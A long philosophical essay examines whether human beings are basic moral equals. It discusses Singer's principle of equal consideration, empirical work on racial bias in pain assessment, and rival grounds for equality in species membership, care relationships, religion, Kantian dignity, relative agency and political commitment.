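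Suppose that a nurse has one dose of painkiller, which would relieve 6 units of pain in patient A and 4 units in patient B. Let *a* be the weight she gives to a unit of A's pain, and *b* the weight she gives to a unit of B's. If she wants to do the most good by her own weights, she gives the dose to A when

6*a* > 4*b*.

Equal consideration requires *a* and *b* to be equal, so A gets the dose. The nurse would give it to B only if she gave B's pain more than one and a half times the weight of A's, perhaps because B was a relative or of her own race, and the principle forbids that. The calculation does not require A and B to have the same capacity to suffer. A may be more sensitive to pain than B, or may have a worse injury.

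Equal treatment requires more than equal consideration. If the dose would relieve 5 units of pain in either patient, the nurse has no reason to prefer one and might toss a coin. When patients have the same injury and respond to the drug in the same way, the dose would bring each the same relief only if they were equally sensitive to pain. An argument for treating the patients alike can therefore rely on their equal capacity to suffer, but considering them equally never depends on it. Equal capacity is also not enough to justify equal treatment, because injuries and drugs vary too.

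If A feels everything more intensely than B, and both suffer the same injuries year after year, A will get the single dose every time. B will never get any relief, even though the nurse counts B's pain at full weight each time. Anyone who thinks that B eventually has a complaint of unfairness must add a principle about how benefits are distributed, because equal consideration alone does not include one.

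The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argued that a being either has interests or lacks them, so the moral worth of those that have them does not come in degrees. Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, replied that having interests is like having money, in that we can ask how much someone has as well as whether they have any. A shrimp, if it feels anything at all, presumably has fewer and simpler experiences than a mammal. Cochrane's argument therefore faces the same difficulty as attempts to base equality on having some degree of reason. Singer avoids this difficulty because he uses the capacity to suffer only to decide whose interests we must consider.

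### Assaulting someone who feels no pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. The law of assault protects them exactly as it protects everyone else, and few people would want to change that. If the right not to be assaulted depended on the capacity to feel pain, these people would have a weaker right or none.

Equal consideration still covers people who can't feel pain, because avoiding pain is only one interest among many. They can still lose the use of a hand, live in fear of an attacker, or suffer humiliation. Injuries may even be more dangerous for them, since pain doesn't warn them that they are hurt. These interests explain why the law should protect them, but also raise the question of whether protection should vary with the size of the interest.

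Some interests seem equally strong in people with different capacities. The brother needs his hands at least as much as his sister needs hers, and poor reasoning does not make him less afraid of a violent neighbour. It is harder to show that people have an equal interest in deciding what happens to their own bodies, because someone with more elaborate plans might have more at stake. It is harder still for the interest in staying alive. McMahan described a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two side tracks. A 20-year-old is stuck on one and a 90-year-old on the other. Some liberals think that whoever diverts the train may send it towards the older person, who has less to lose. Many others think that equality requires a coin toss. Equal consideration supports the first view, since the two interests in survival are of the same kind but probably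 differ in size.

The criminal law is closer to the second group. Murdering a 90-year-old is the same crime as murdering a 20-year-old, although the older victim loses fewer years. A utilitarian can explain this by the effects of a general rule. Courts would be bad at measuring what each victim had lost, killers would exploit any lighter penalty, and old people would live in fear. These claims are plausible, but they make the old person's equal protection depend on the loss being hard to measure. If courts could measure it easily and reliably, and nobody was frightened as a result, the utilitarian would have to reconsider, but most people would still think the two murders equally wrong.

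### When doctors judge pain

Measuring other people's suffering is difficult, and the mistakes are systematic. One study found that American emergency rooms gave painkillers to 57 percent of black patients with broken limbs and 74 percent of white ones, although the patients reported similar pain. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) later tested whether false beliefs about biology might partly explain this gap.

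The first participants were 92 white American adults without medical training. Each rated how much pain a black or a white person would feel in 18 situations, such as slamming a hand in a car door. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between black and white people. Eleven of the statements were false, including the claim that black people's skin is thicker. About 73 percent of participants marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated the black person's pain lower than the white person's, while those who accepted few showed no difference.

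The second study used 222 white medical students and residents. Each read two invented cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone, one with a black patient and the other with a white patient. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. The researchers counted a narcotic as the accurate choice because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed one in both cases. About half of the trainees thought at least one of the false statements could be true. Those who held more of the false beliefs rated the black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's and were about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend accurate treatment for the black patient. Those who held few of them rated the black patient's pain about half a point higher, but recommended accurate treatment about equally often for both patients.

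The effects were small, the patients were hypothetical, and a survey of this kind cannot show that the beliefs caused the bias. The result for treatment also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the alternative models. Trainees with more false beliefs differed from the others mainly in rating the white patient's pain higher, rather than the black patient's lower. Hoffman and colleagues thought this might reflect extra sympathy for members of one's own group.

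*False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 non-white trainees from the same survey. These trainees accepted the false statements about as often as the white trainees did, but their beliefs did not predict any bias. The group was small and a re-analysis is not an independent replication, but the result suggests that a false belief about pain does not lead to unequal treatment by itself. Lloyd and colleagues (2021) later found that medical providers and laypeople failed to judge accurately whether black people's pain was genuine.

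This evidence concerns what happens when someone's treatment depends on another person's estimate of their pain. It is not evidence that black and white people have different capacities to suffer. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that would give either of two patients 6 units of relief. The doctor sincerely gives their pain equal weight but estimates one patient's relief at 5.5. That half-unit error is enough to send the dose to the other patient every time, even if the doctor is not hostile to anyone. Hoffman told the University of Virginia that many people who reject prejudice still believe in these biological differences.

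The doctor's mistake here is about the facts, so it doesn't count against Singer's principle. But anyone who accepts the principle should care how often doctors make such mistakes. If doctors systematically misjudge some groups, a fixed protocol that offers the same drug to everyone with the same fracture may serve patients' interests better than case-by-case judgement, even though it ignores some real differences between them. This reason for equal treatment does not assume that patients are equally sensitive.

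### Do some beings' interests count for more?

Singer concluded that if a dose of painkiller would relieve 6 units of pain in a dog and 4 in a human being, and nothing else is at stake, the dog should get it. Many people cannot accept this. In Arneson's example, we must choose between giving a toothache to a child and giving a slightly worse one to a young rat. Equal consideration presumably favours sparing the rat. Arneson thought this contradicted common sense, which Singer regarded as a poor guide.

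The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defended a view closer to common sense. Animals matter morally for their own sake, but they have a lower moral status than people, so the same harm matters less when it happens to them. If a unit of human pain counts twice as much as a unit of a dog's pain, relieving a person's pain matters more than relieving a dog's pain that is 50 percent greater. Kagan also argued that the rival view, on which people and animals have the same status, has implausible consequences for distribution. Many people think that we should give priority to those who are worse off. A mouse's life contains far less value than a human life, so if mice had our status, we would apparently have to devote most of our effort to helping them.

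Singer's side can answer the argument about distribution without accepting a hierarchy. Crummett (2020) argued in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* that the same reasoning, with some modifications, also undermines Kagan's own view. If so, the problem comes from the principle of helping the worse off, or from how Kagan applied it, and gives no special support to unequal status. Equal consideration does not itself include that principle.

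A more basic reply is to ask what makes the dog's pain count for less. If the answer is that the dog has weaker mental capacities, the brother's pain should apparently count for less than his sister's. Kagan favoured a limited hierarchy, with a few broad levels of status instead of a continuous scale, which would let him put all ordinary adults on the same level. But he would then have to explain why the large gap between a person and a dog matters while the smaller one between the siblings does not. Arneson described a similar theory, *Threshold Utilitarianism*, on which a child's pleasure in a sweet counts for more than a monkey's identical pleasure because the child is above a certain level of cognitive ability. He noted that it fits common sense better than Singer's view, but that the threshold is still difficult to justify.

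Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argued that Singer had failed to show that favouring human beings is a mere prejudice. He suggested that most people really favour those who are, or could have been, rational and self-conscious, though he was not confident that this view could be adequately defended. It would protect a person born with a severe impairment who could have been rational, but it makes status depend on a life that the person never had.

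The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, presented equal consideration as a compromise between the two views. People can usually plan, remember and dread what is coming, so a harm to a person often damages more interests than the corresponding harm to an animal. Someone who gives every interest the same weight will therefore often favour the person, as Kagan would. Equal consideration and Kagan's view give different answers when the interests are alike, as they may be when a person and an animal each have a toothache.

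### Is the principle egalitarian at all?

Zuolo doubted that equal consideration deserves its reputation as an egalitarian principle. It requires us to give two interests the same weight if they are the same size, which he called *equality by coincidence*. Usually we can't measure interests exactly, so we may treat them as equal for lack of any reason to do otherwise, which he called *equality by ignorance*. He thought equality by coincidence was obvious and equality by ignorance was an embarrassment, since the equality would disappear as soon as we learned to measure better.

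Zuolo added that ignorance does not even justify a presumption of equality. The philosopher David DeGrazia had argued that we should regard the lives of human beings and animals as equally valuable if we have no good reason to regard them as unequal. Zuolo thought that without such a reason we should suspend judgement. In an earlier article, he had concluded from the case of pain that the difficulties of comparing different individuals' interests cannot be overcome, and that equality must rest on moral status instead.

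One reply to Zuolo is that the equality lies in the weight given to each unit of interest, rather than in the interests themselves. In the painkiller example, the nurse knows that the interests are unequal, 6 against 4, but she gives each unit the same weight. This equality does not depend on coincidence or ignorance. Nor is it trivial, since a slave-owner who knew that a whipping hurt a slave as much as it would have hurt him, but gave the slave's pain a tenth of the weight, would have violated the principle. Zuolo accepted that the principle forbids this kind of discrimination, but considered it a minimal form of equality.

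Singer answered the worry about measurement by saying that precision is not essential. He argued that even if we prevented animal suffering only when humans would certainly lose far less than the animals gained, we would still have to change farming and animal experiments radically. Similarly, a nurse can see without measuring anything that a patient with a crushed leg is worse off than one with a bruised thumb. This reply works well for large differences but helps less in close cases, where the half-point errors in the study of medical trainees would matter most.

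Zuolo's charge that the principle is minimal is harder to answer. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, a reader of Singer's chapter imagined a defender of slavery before the American Civil War who claimed to have considered black people's interests and found that slavery served them. Singer would have to reply, correctly, that she was wrong about the facts. But the reader thought that egalitarians would accuse her of a moral mistake as well as a factual one. The principle rules out discounting the interests of slaves, but it gives no separate ground for objecting to someone who weighs those interests equally, misjudges them and concludes that slaves should have a master.

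### Richer interests

Arneson gave the name *Singer Problem* to the difficulty of ranking human beings above animals by their cognitive capacities without also ranking some human beings above others. Singer tried to avoid this difficulty by dropping the ranking and claiming equality for the like interests of all animals, including humans. Arneson suspected that comparing interests would bring the ranking back. Singer allowed that people usually have richer and more complex interests than other animals. A rat, for example, has no interest of the same quality as a child's interest in learning arithmetic. But a creative genius likewise has richer interests than an ordinary person. If an engineer wants to finish a great bridge, her brother wants to finish a garden shed, and the government can help only one of them, equal consideration may favour her every time.

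How serious this is depends on what makes a life go well. If the highest intellectual achievements count for far more than any lesser satisfaction, most people's interests will have very little weight beside those of a gifted few. Hedonism is the opposite extreme, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. If pleasures differ only in amount, the brother's pleasure in his shed counts as much as an equal pleasure his sister takes in her bridge. Singer first stated equal consideration in terms of people's preferences but, as Zuolo noted, had become a hedonist by 2014. His hedonism gives him a good answer to Arneson about the siblings.

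Hedonism also removes one of Singer's reasons for favouring people over animals. A hedonist can prefer the child's interest in arithmetic to the rat's comforts only because arithmetic will bring the child, or other people, more pleasure in the end, not because it is a finer interest. If Singer says instead that the finer interest counts for more in itself, he can keep the preference for the child, but he must explain why the engineer's finer interests do not count for more than her brother's.

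## Could something other than a capacity make all humans equal?

The engineer reasons better than her brother and may have richer interests, but she is no more human than he is and no more their mother's child. These properties don't come in degrees, so an argument for equality based on one of them seems to avoid the argument from variation.

Lipshitz (2018), in *A Defense of Basic Equality*, imagines a city called Knowersville, where philosophers have discovered the one property that gives people their moral status and inventors sell a cheap chip that measures it. A Professor Rush proposes that votes, places in good hospitals and the protection of rights should all depend on each citizen's reading. Rush could rank citizens this way if the property were reason, but not if it were being human, because every citizen would then have the same reading.

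Sharing a property is not enough to make people equal in moral status. Everyone is under ten feet tall, for example, and this gives nobody moral status. Lipshitz therefore required the property to be morally significant and acceptable to people whatever their religion or metaphysics. Defending the equality of all humans and only humans also requires a property that every human has and no other creature does.

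### Being human

In 1962 two American philosophers, Gregory Vlastos and William Frankena, defended equality by appealing to our humanity. Vlastos held that each person has a worth that does not depend on merit. Frankena held that we should treat all people as equals simply because they are human. But he explained that people are human because they have emotions and desires and can think, which lets them enjoy a good life in a way that animals cannot. These are capacities, and people have them to different degrees.

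Lipshitz thought that this usually happens when someone tries to explain why being human matters. If the explanation mentions reason, agency or virtue, the argument from variation applies again. If it mentions only biology, it is hard to see why the property has any moral importance. McMahan (2000), in *Animal Ethics*, pointed out that members of some species vary widely in physical form, and doubted that a shared body shape could separate people morally from animals.

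Perhaps being human matters as a relationship, in the way that belonging to the same family does. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepted that parents have special reasons to look after their own children. But he thought that sharing a species was more like sharing a race, since both are purely biological relations, which depend on ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, and neither is close or personal.

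The comparison with race shows that a biological grouping needs a justification before anyone may rely on it. But racists deny equal status to people who would otherwise have it, while an appeal to our common humanity extends it to people whom a test of reasoning would exclude. McMahan replied that partiality towards our own species helps a small number of severely impaired people but encourages us to treat far more animals as mere means to our ends.

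Lipshitz also discussed an intelligent alien, which many people would regard as our equal although it is not human. The example doesn't refute the claim that being human is *enough* for equal status. But anyone who regards the alien as an equal needs a second basis for status, presumably some capacity, and must explain why it gives the alien exactly the same status that being human gives the brother.

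### A norm for the whole kind

Some philosophers argue that a person's moral status depends on the kind of being they are rather than on what they can do as an individual. Human beings normally reason, so even a human being who will never reason belongs to a rational kind and has the status that goes with it. McMahan replied with a thought experiment in which every human being is born sinful and deserves hell unless Jesus saves them, except for one woman whom God created without sin and who has never heard of Jesus. If God should treat her according to her kind, he should send her to hell with the unsaved. Most people would say that a just God would consider whether she herself was sinful.

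A defender could answer that punishment must depend on what an individual is like, while basic status need not. The distinction is fair, since basic status is supposed to be unearned. But the defender must still explain why the abilities of most human beings should determine the status of one who lacks them.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar tried to explain this by treating the normal human life as a standard that belongs to the nature of the species, not as a statistical generalisation about its members. A child who lacks the genes for normal brain growth has suffered a misfortune, whereas a dog that cannot reason has not. If a doctor could supply the genes, Kumar thought, respect for the child's nature would require it. This view has an advantage over appeals to capacity, because a standard applies equally to people who meet it and people who fall short of it.

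McMahan asked why a standard drawn from other people's natures should affect the status of someone who does not share them. He also examined a second reading of Kumar, on which every human being has an inner tendency to develop reason, even if something blocks it. This tendency would presumably be genetic. But some people may lack the necessary genes, while others have them and something stops them from working. Two people with equally severe impairments would then differ in moral status because of a genetic detail. The tendency also comes in degrees, so the argument from variation applies to this reading after all. One child needs only food and shelter to develop reason, while others would need more and more outside help.

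Martha Nussbaum's version of the species view concerns what it means for a creature to flourish. She holds that all members of a species are equal, and that no species ranks above another. Lipshitz reported that she appeals to the awe we feel towards living species, and objected that people feel more awe at Isaac Newton than at most other humans. If status were based on awe, Newton would apparently have a higher status than they do. The appeal to species has also been criticised for putting humans first and entrenching their privileges. Fasel (2025), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, denied this, and argued that even giving human rights priority for a time would not make his theory objectionably human-centred.

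The idea of flourishing is most useful for deciding what help people need. It explains why a child who cannot learn to speak has lost something, while a rabbit that cannot speak has not. However, it does not determine how much one person's flourishing should count against another's. Someone could accept that the siblings should flourish by the same human standard and still think the engineer's flourishing matters more.

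Any such standard may also exclude some of the people it was meant to protect. Kittay objected in *Equality, Dignity and Disability* that Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes practical reasoning and political life, which some people can never achieve. Nussbaum regards lives without them as human but tragic. Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and cerebral palsy, and Kittay described her life as full of love, music and laughter, and in no way tragic.

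### Some mother's child

When Sesha was 32, she moved into a small residential home. The director saw an aide wheel her, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her bedroom, close to the shared rooms. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity and quickly had her moved to a more private bedroom. Sesha cannot speak, and she may not have felt embarrassed. If her dignity depended on her ability to make choices about her privacy, it is unclear what the director was protecting.

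Kittay concluded that dignity comes from relationships of care. Nobody survives infancy unless someone looks after them, and a good carer acts for the child's own sake. Kittay argued that only a being with worth of its own merits such devotion, and that carers, who have worth themselves, confer worth on the people they care for. Every living person is therefore "some mother's child", where a mother is any man or woman who takes responsibility for a dependent person. The siblings and Sesha all share this property, regardless of how well they can reason.

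A person either has received care or has not, but some children have devoted parents while others get barely enough care to survive. If care confers worth, why does more care not confer more worth? Kittay insisted that dignity has no degrees, but that is what she needed to show. She has a better answer if care *recognises* a worth that the child already has, because a neglected child then has full worth that someone has failed to respond to. But then the worth does not come from the care. Kittay wrote that caring relationships confer worth and acknowledge it at the same time, and it is hard to see how they could do both for the same worth.

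This difficulty arises in practice with abandoned babies. Kittay considered a newborn whom nobody in the community would have been willing to care for. She accepted that such a baby did not yet have equal dignity, though it might share in a dignity that belongs to human beings as a group. In our own society, she argued, other people would have been willing to care for an abandoned baby, and their willingness gives the baby the equal dignity that abandonment violates. On this view, abandonment is wrong in most actual cases, but a newborn's equal status depends on the attitudes of adults. Under the law of homicide, by contrast, it is irrelevant whether anyone wanted the victim.

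McMahan argued that special relationships give reasons only to the people in them. Visiting Martians, for example, would have no relationship of their own with severely impaired human beings. The Martians might have to treat them well for the sake of other humans, much as they should spare people's pets. The same worry applies to Kittay's theory, because an assault on Sesha wrongs Sesha herself and would be just as serious if she had no surviving family.

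Kittay can reply that she is appealing to consistency rather than to a bond between strangers. Anyone who claims care and protection as some mother's child must accept the same claim from every other mother's child. This reply works for strangers, but it may also extend to pets, since people can care devotedly for a dog for its own sake. Kittay accepts that animals have dignity, neither more nor less than ours, but holds that respecting it means something different for each form of life. A tiger needs freedom to hunt, and a person needs a home. Her argument therefore does not separate human beings from other animals in the way that most legal systems do.

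Kittay's view does include wrongdoers, whose equality may be harder to defend with theories based on moral ability. In *Why Equality?*, Kelly (2010) discussed John Kekes's view that torturers and concentration camp guards deserve less consideration than other people because of their actions. Kittay thought that we call someone a mother's child precisely when we are in danger of forgetting his humanity, as we may with a criminal we want to punish. A court that gives the guard a fair trial acts on a similar thought. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* concludes that it is futile to look for a proof that Kittay or McMahan is right, and that philosophers would do better to discuss the convictions behind each view.

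### Equal under God

The English philosopher John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that creatures of the same species, born with the same faculties, should be equal and not subject to one another. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), Waldron argued that species membership could not be Locke's basis for equality, because Locke doubted that nature divides creatures into species with sharp boundaries. On Waldron's reading, Locke based equality on the ability to reach knowledge of God through abstract thought. Kirby classed having *some* such ability as a bare property, and people presumably differ in how much of it they have.

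Besides appealing to this ability, Locke described people as servants of one master, God, who sent them into the world on his business. If they belong to God, no person may use others as if they existed to serve that person's purposes. But a master can put one servant in charge of the rest. Locke allowed that God could set one person above others by clearly declaring his will, but denied that God had done so. His argument therefore depends on what God has chosen as well as on what people can do.

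Waldron defended his own religious ground for equality in *One Another's Equals* (2017). He relied on several properties together, including reason, personal autonomy and the capacities for moral thought and love. He united these properties through a Christian story about each human life, in which God creates a person who may sin, repent and find redemption. The same story can be told of the engineer and her brother. If their creator cares equally about how each story ends, the difference in their abilities hardly matters.

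This would be a reason for equality, not just a way to distinguish humans from other beings. But belief in God doesn't guarantee belief in equality without the further premise that God values people equally. Hastings Rashdall, an Anglican clergyman and philosopher of the early twentieth century, rejected basic equality and thought that the good of "higher" races might require the sacrifice of others. Appealing to the soul raises problems too. McMahan asked when souls first appeared in evolution, and what happens to an embryo's soul if the embryo splits into twins. He didn't think anyone could answer these questions satisfactorily.

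A religious justification is politically difficult because equal laws also bind people who do not believe in God. Kelly pointed out that governments use principles of equality to justify coercion, so satisfying the people who already hold those principles is not enough. An atheist whom the state taxes or imprisons could reasonably want a justification that doesn't start from creation. Lipshitz ruled out religious grounds for this reason, but accepted that individuals may believe in equality because of their faith.

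A defender of Waldron might say that citizens can support the same laws for different reasons. A Christian can appeal to creation and an atheist to something else, and the courts need not choose between them. This could explain how a divided society keeps its equal laws, but it does not help an atheist who doubts equality and wants to know what else could justify it. Waldron argued that Locke's religious approach was better than that of liberals such as Rawls. Kelly disagreed and defended Rawls. Even if Waldron is right philosophically, a judge in a secular state could not give his religious reason in a judgment.

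### Dignity outside experience

Immanuel Kant offered a ground for equality that is neither religious nor measurable by any chip. He held that persons have a dignity beyond any price because they can give themselves the moral law. The freedom this requires lies outside the world of experience, where psychologists find that some people have more self-control than others. On this view, differences in the siblings' observable abilities cannot show that one has more dignity than the other.

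In his 1962 essay "The Idea of Equality", Bernard Williams objected that Kant had produced a secular version of the belief that we are all children of God, and that it was just as metaphysical. He also argued that moral agency must have a basis in experience, because we decide whether someone is responsible by looking at what he knew and how far he could control himself. Both knowledge and self-control come in degrees. Williams asked what remains of the claim that two people are equal as moral agents if we hold them responsible to different extents.

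A follower of Kant could answer that courts assess how people use their freedom on particular occasions, and that the freedom itself is the same in everyone. But if no observation could show that two people have different amounts of this freedom, none could show that they have the same amount, or that Sesha has any. Kant's theory thus avoids the argument from variation by making equality impossible to check, and anyone who doubts equality has as much reason to doubt the theory.

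### Doing the best one can

A different approach accepts that abilities vary and looks for something equal in how people can use them. Kirby found the idea in a 1944 article by Herbert Spiegelberg, who held that the moral value of an effort depends on how much of our ability we put into it, not on what it achieves. Kirby compared people to boxes of different sizes, any of which can be half full or completely full.

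He distinguished *ethical value*, the value of what someone achieves, from *moral value*, the value of their performance relative to what they could have achieved.

1. All, or nearly all, human beings have some degree of agency.
2. Agency enables a person to achieve some amount *e* of ethical value, between 0 and a personal maximum *r*.
3. People with more agency have a higher maximum.
4. The moral value *m* of a person's performance is *e*/*r*.
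5. Anyone can achieve any *e* from 0 to *r*, so anyone can achieve any *m* from 0 to 1.
6. This equal ability has very weighty implications for how we should treat people.
7. All, or nearly all, human beings are therefore equals in a basic moral property.

Suppose the engineer's maximum is 50 and her brother's is 10. If she achieves 20 and he achieves 8, she has done more good, but her moral value is 20/50, or 0.4, and his is 8/10, or 0.8. Each could have scored anything from 0 to 1. The third step accepts that more agency brings more of something, so the argument from variation already applies there, and dividing by *r* cancels its effect.

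The arithmetic alone proves little, since every car can reach 100 percent of its own top speed, but that doesn't make all cars equally good. The argument depends on the moral claim that performance should be judged relative to ability. Many people believe something like this when they admire a poor person's small gift more than a rich person's large one. They might still ask why an equal ability to earn that admiration should give anyone rights.

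Kirby tentatively answered with an example of two people who live equally good lives. One has great abilities and becomes a leader who saves the nation from crises. The other has modest abilities, stays in the village, raises a family and is good to the people nearby. Kirby suggested that the villager's best efforts mattering so much less to the world is a kind of injustice, and that people with an equal ability to achieve moral value should, as far as possible, have an equal ability to achieve ethical value. This might support policies that give people more equal opportunities to make a difference.

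Such an argument works fairly well for voting, because the state can give the brother's vote the same effect as his sister's even if it can't equalise much else. Its bearing on assault is less obvious, because someone could agree that the siblings are equally able to do their best and still see no connection with how severely a court should punish whoever hits them.

The fifth step also needs a continuous range of options. If the brother could achieve only 0, 5 or 10, his possible scores would be 0, 0.5 and 1, while his sister might have many more. Kirby acknowledged this problem but noted that everyone could still reach their own best and worst. He also accepted that the argument needs a theory of when people are responsible for what they achieve. Its practical conclusion, he conceded, might not follow or might not be fundamental enough. He presented the argument as a direction for further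 research, not as a solution.

The argument also fails to cover people with no agency at all. A newborn who grows up will have some ability to do good over a lifetime, but a person who never acquires any has a maximum of 0, and *e*/0 is undefined. These cases need not refute Kirby's argument, because he claimed equality only for "all (or nearly all)" human beings, but the law of assault has no similar exception.

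### Reasons and boundaries

Membership of the human species determines who is included, but it does not explain why those included are equals. It is still a useful boundary for the law, because officials can nearly always tell who is human without examining anyone's mind. The standard of a normal human life describes what people need but gives no reason to weigh their needs equally. Kittay gives a reason to care about people whom the other theories neglect, and her appeal to consistency supports extending the same concern to strangers, but her claim that care is the source of equal worth is weaker.

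Waldron's theology and Kant's theory of freedom would both explain equality if they were true, but a state can't expect all its citizens to accept either. Kirby's relative property requires no faith and explains how unequal people could be equal in something important. But who is included still depends on agency, which is a capacity. None of these proposals yet offers a reason for equality that covers every human being and that a sceptical citizen would have to accept. Phillips thinks looking for a shared property was a mistake from the start.

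## Can equality rest on a commitment instead of a fact?

The brother has a vote because the law gives him one. If the legislature repealed that law, he would lose his vote even though he hadn't changed. Some philosophers think that human equality works the same way. On their view, people become equals by deciding to treat one another as equals, so nobody needs to find a property that all human beings share.

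Margaret Macdonald's *Natural Rights* (1947) is an early statement of the view. Macdonald, a British philosopher, rejected the theory that reason can discover rights in human nature. To assert that all men are of equal worth, she wrote, "is not to state a fact but to choose a side". She thought people could defend such a choice with reasons but couldn't prove it correct.

Hannah Arendt, a Jewish philosopher who fled Nazi Germany and was stateless for years, denied that people are born equal. She wrote that they become equal as members of a group "on the strength of our decision to guarantee ...". Phillips (2021), in *Unconditional Equals*, took from Arendt the idea that people create equality rather than discover it. But Arendt's guarantee covers only fellow members of a political community, and only their political rights. In 1959 she criticised the forced desegregation of American schools,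 arguing that social discrimination is compatible with political equality, though she insisted on equal rights to vote and to marry across racial lines. Phillips replied that social discrimination undermines political equality, because children who get worse schooling grow up to have less political power.

Waldron's *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) describes how the law can make people equals by raising their rank. Dignity once meant high rank, which brought legal privileges. English creditors, for example, could have a commoner arrested for debt, but not a peer. Waldron argues that modern law has extended a high rank to everyone, so an ordinary defendant can expect some of the respect that courts once kept for the nobility. The height of the rank matters because a government could also make people equals by treating everyone as badly as it once treated serfs.

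### What a decision can settle

Carter's account of status suggests that a legislature can create equal citizens much as it creates licensed drivers. But people usually can't choose the reasons for their decisions. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour outside a school, one reason is the distance a car travels before it stops, which the legislature can't choose. That distance was a reason for the limit before anyone voted, and it would still be one if a later legislature abolished the limit.

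Someone who calls equality a commitment may mean only that people create equal status by decision, which is true of legal status. They may also mean that the reasons for creating it depend on what people decide. Waldron accepts only the first claim. He thinks the law can give everyone a high rank, but in *One Another's Equals* he still looked for the human qualities that would justify doing so. He and other critics call the attempt to do without such qualities "decisionism".

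Phillips is harder to classify. She dislikes the word "decisionism" and denies that a commitment without a factual ground has to be arbitrary or subjective. She argues that people fought for equality over centuries and had reasons for doing so. Yet she also writes that we cannot prove that we ought to treat people as equals. Her main argument is that looking for such a proof does harm.

### How a justification becomes a condition

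If people are equals because they can reason, then anyone who cannot reason, or whom others believe to be poor at it, seems to have no claim to equality. The ability that was meant to justify equality becomes a test that people must pass. Phillips added that the people who write the test tend to describe humanity in their own image. She borrowed the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter's complaint that they "over-represent" their own type of human being. Phillips concluded that equality should be unconditional.

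Like Dworkin, Phillips distinguished treating people as equals from treating them identically, and she defended India's reserved places for the lowest castes and the British Labour Party's all-women shortlists. Treating people as equals also doesn't require liking or admiring them. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff had argued against basic equality on the grounds that a sadistic rapist is a worse person than his victim. Phillips thought this confused equal status with moral merit, and she avoided the phrase "moral equality" because it invites that confusion. She pointed out that the people we despise are the ones who most need equality before the law, a fair trial and protection from torture.

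A property can justify equal status without being a condition of it. In Kirby's schema, whatever has a certain property has moral worth, but a being without that property may have moral worth too. Similarly, a rule that gives pensioners free bus travel does not stop the council from giving it to schoolchildren. To exclude Kittay's daughter Sesha, one would have to add the premise that reason is the only source of equal status.

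Phillips's argument is more persuasive as a claim about what happens in practice. If reason is the only basis offered for equality, people who seem to lack it have to wait for someone to find another. She also suggested that giving any justification can imply room for doubt. In an 1852 speech on American independence, the former slave Frederick Douglass refused to argue that slaves were men, saying that the time called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

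Phillips thought that several philosophers still looking for a ground for equality had shown they could do without one. Carter gives good reasons for not inspecting people's abilities, so she asked why he still requires people to share an ability. Arneson suggested that a belief in basic equality protects us from exaggerating our own abilities and despising other people, but he did not think this settled the matter. He thought all the available positions were bad and told his readers to choose among them. Phillips would have preferred him to stop looking for a ground and get on with treating people as equals.

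### Does the history show that shared features are the wrong ground?

Most of the evidence for Phillips's argument is historical. In the mid-sixteenth century, the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and the friar Bartolomé de las Casas debated at Valladolid how the indigenous peoples of the Americas should be treated. Sepúlveda had written that these peoples were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults and women to men. Las Casas, on one reading, ranked people by their closeness to God. Phillips noted that this older standard allowed much inequality, but everyone could hope to meet it. Once people appealed to nature instead, they could treat whole groups as permanently unfit. Even Las Casas appealed to natural differences to justify bringing slaves from Africa, which he later regretted.

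Later laws wrote such tests into the right to vote or to become a citizen:

- In 1918 Britain gave the vote to men at 21, but to women only over the age of 30, and only if they met a property qualification or were university graduates.
- In French West and Equatorial Africa, colonial subjects could apply for full citizenship if they spoke and wrote French, earned enough and showed high enough moral standards. Very few Africans succeeded.
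- Some southern American states set black voters literacy tests until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

These examples do not show that a shared capacity is a false ground for equality. Lawmakers who kept women from voting because they thought women could not reason were wrong about women. Someone who grounded equality in reason could have told them so, as Mary Wollstonecraft did when she extended to women Rousseau's claim that men are truly virtuous only if their virtues come from reason. Similarly, if a court convicts innocent people because the police lie to it, the remedy is to get better evidence, not to stop relying on evidence.

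Phillips replied that such exclusions were too persistent to be mistakes in applying a sound principle. People at the time could see where the principle led. In 1680 Robert Filmer ridiculed government by the consent of the people because "the people" would have to include women, children and servants. In 1869 Mill called the subjection of women a relic of the past, but Phillips argued that the nineteenth century had tightened the restrictions on women and hardened ideas about race. Phillips (2025), in *Why egalitarians need history*, went further and argued that some forms of equality were possible only because they excluded people. Athenian citizens had time for their assemblies because slaves and other non-citizens did the work. White settlers in America could be unusually equal among themselves because they had taken plentiful land from people they refused to treat as equals.

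This is good evidence against the story that equality spreads as people notice inconsistencies, but it also weakens the case against shared features. If settlers wanted land and slave-owners wanted labour, they had a motive to exclude people whatever equality was based on. Commitments have been just as easy to limit. In the American Declaration of Independence, the signatories "hold" certain truths to be self-evident, and Phillips herself described the Declaration as a highly compromised commitment. Showing that shared features make exclusion more likely would require a comparison with societies that committed themselves to equality without appealing to any shared feature, and there have been few. "Ideas are powerful," Phillips wrote, "but not that powerful". She claimed only that certain ways of thinking make exclusions easier to justify or overlook, which Phillips (2024), in *When equality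 needs no justification*, called providing "alibis" for them.

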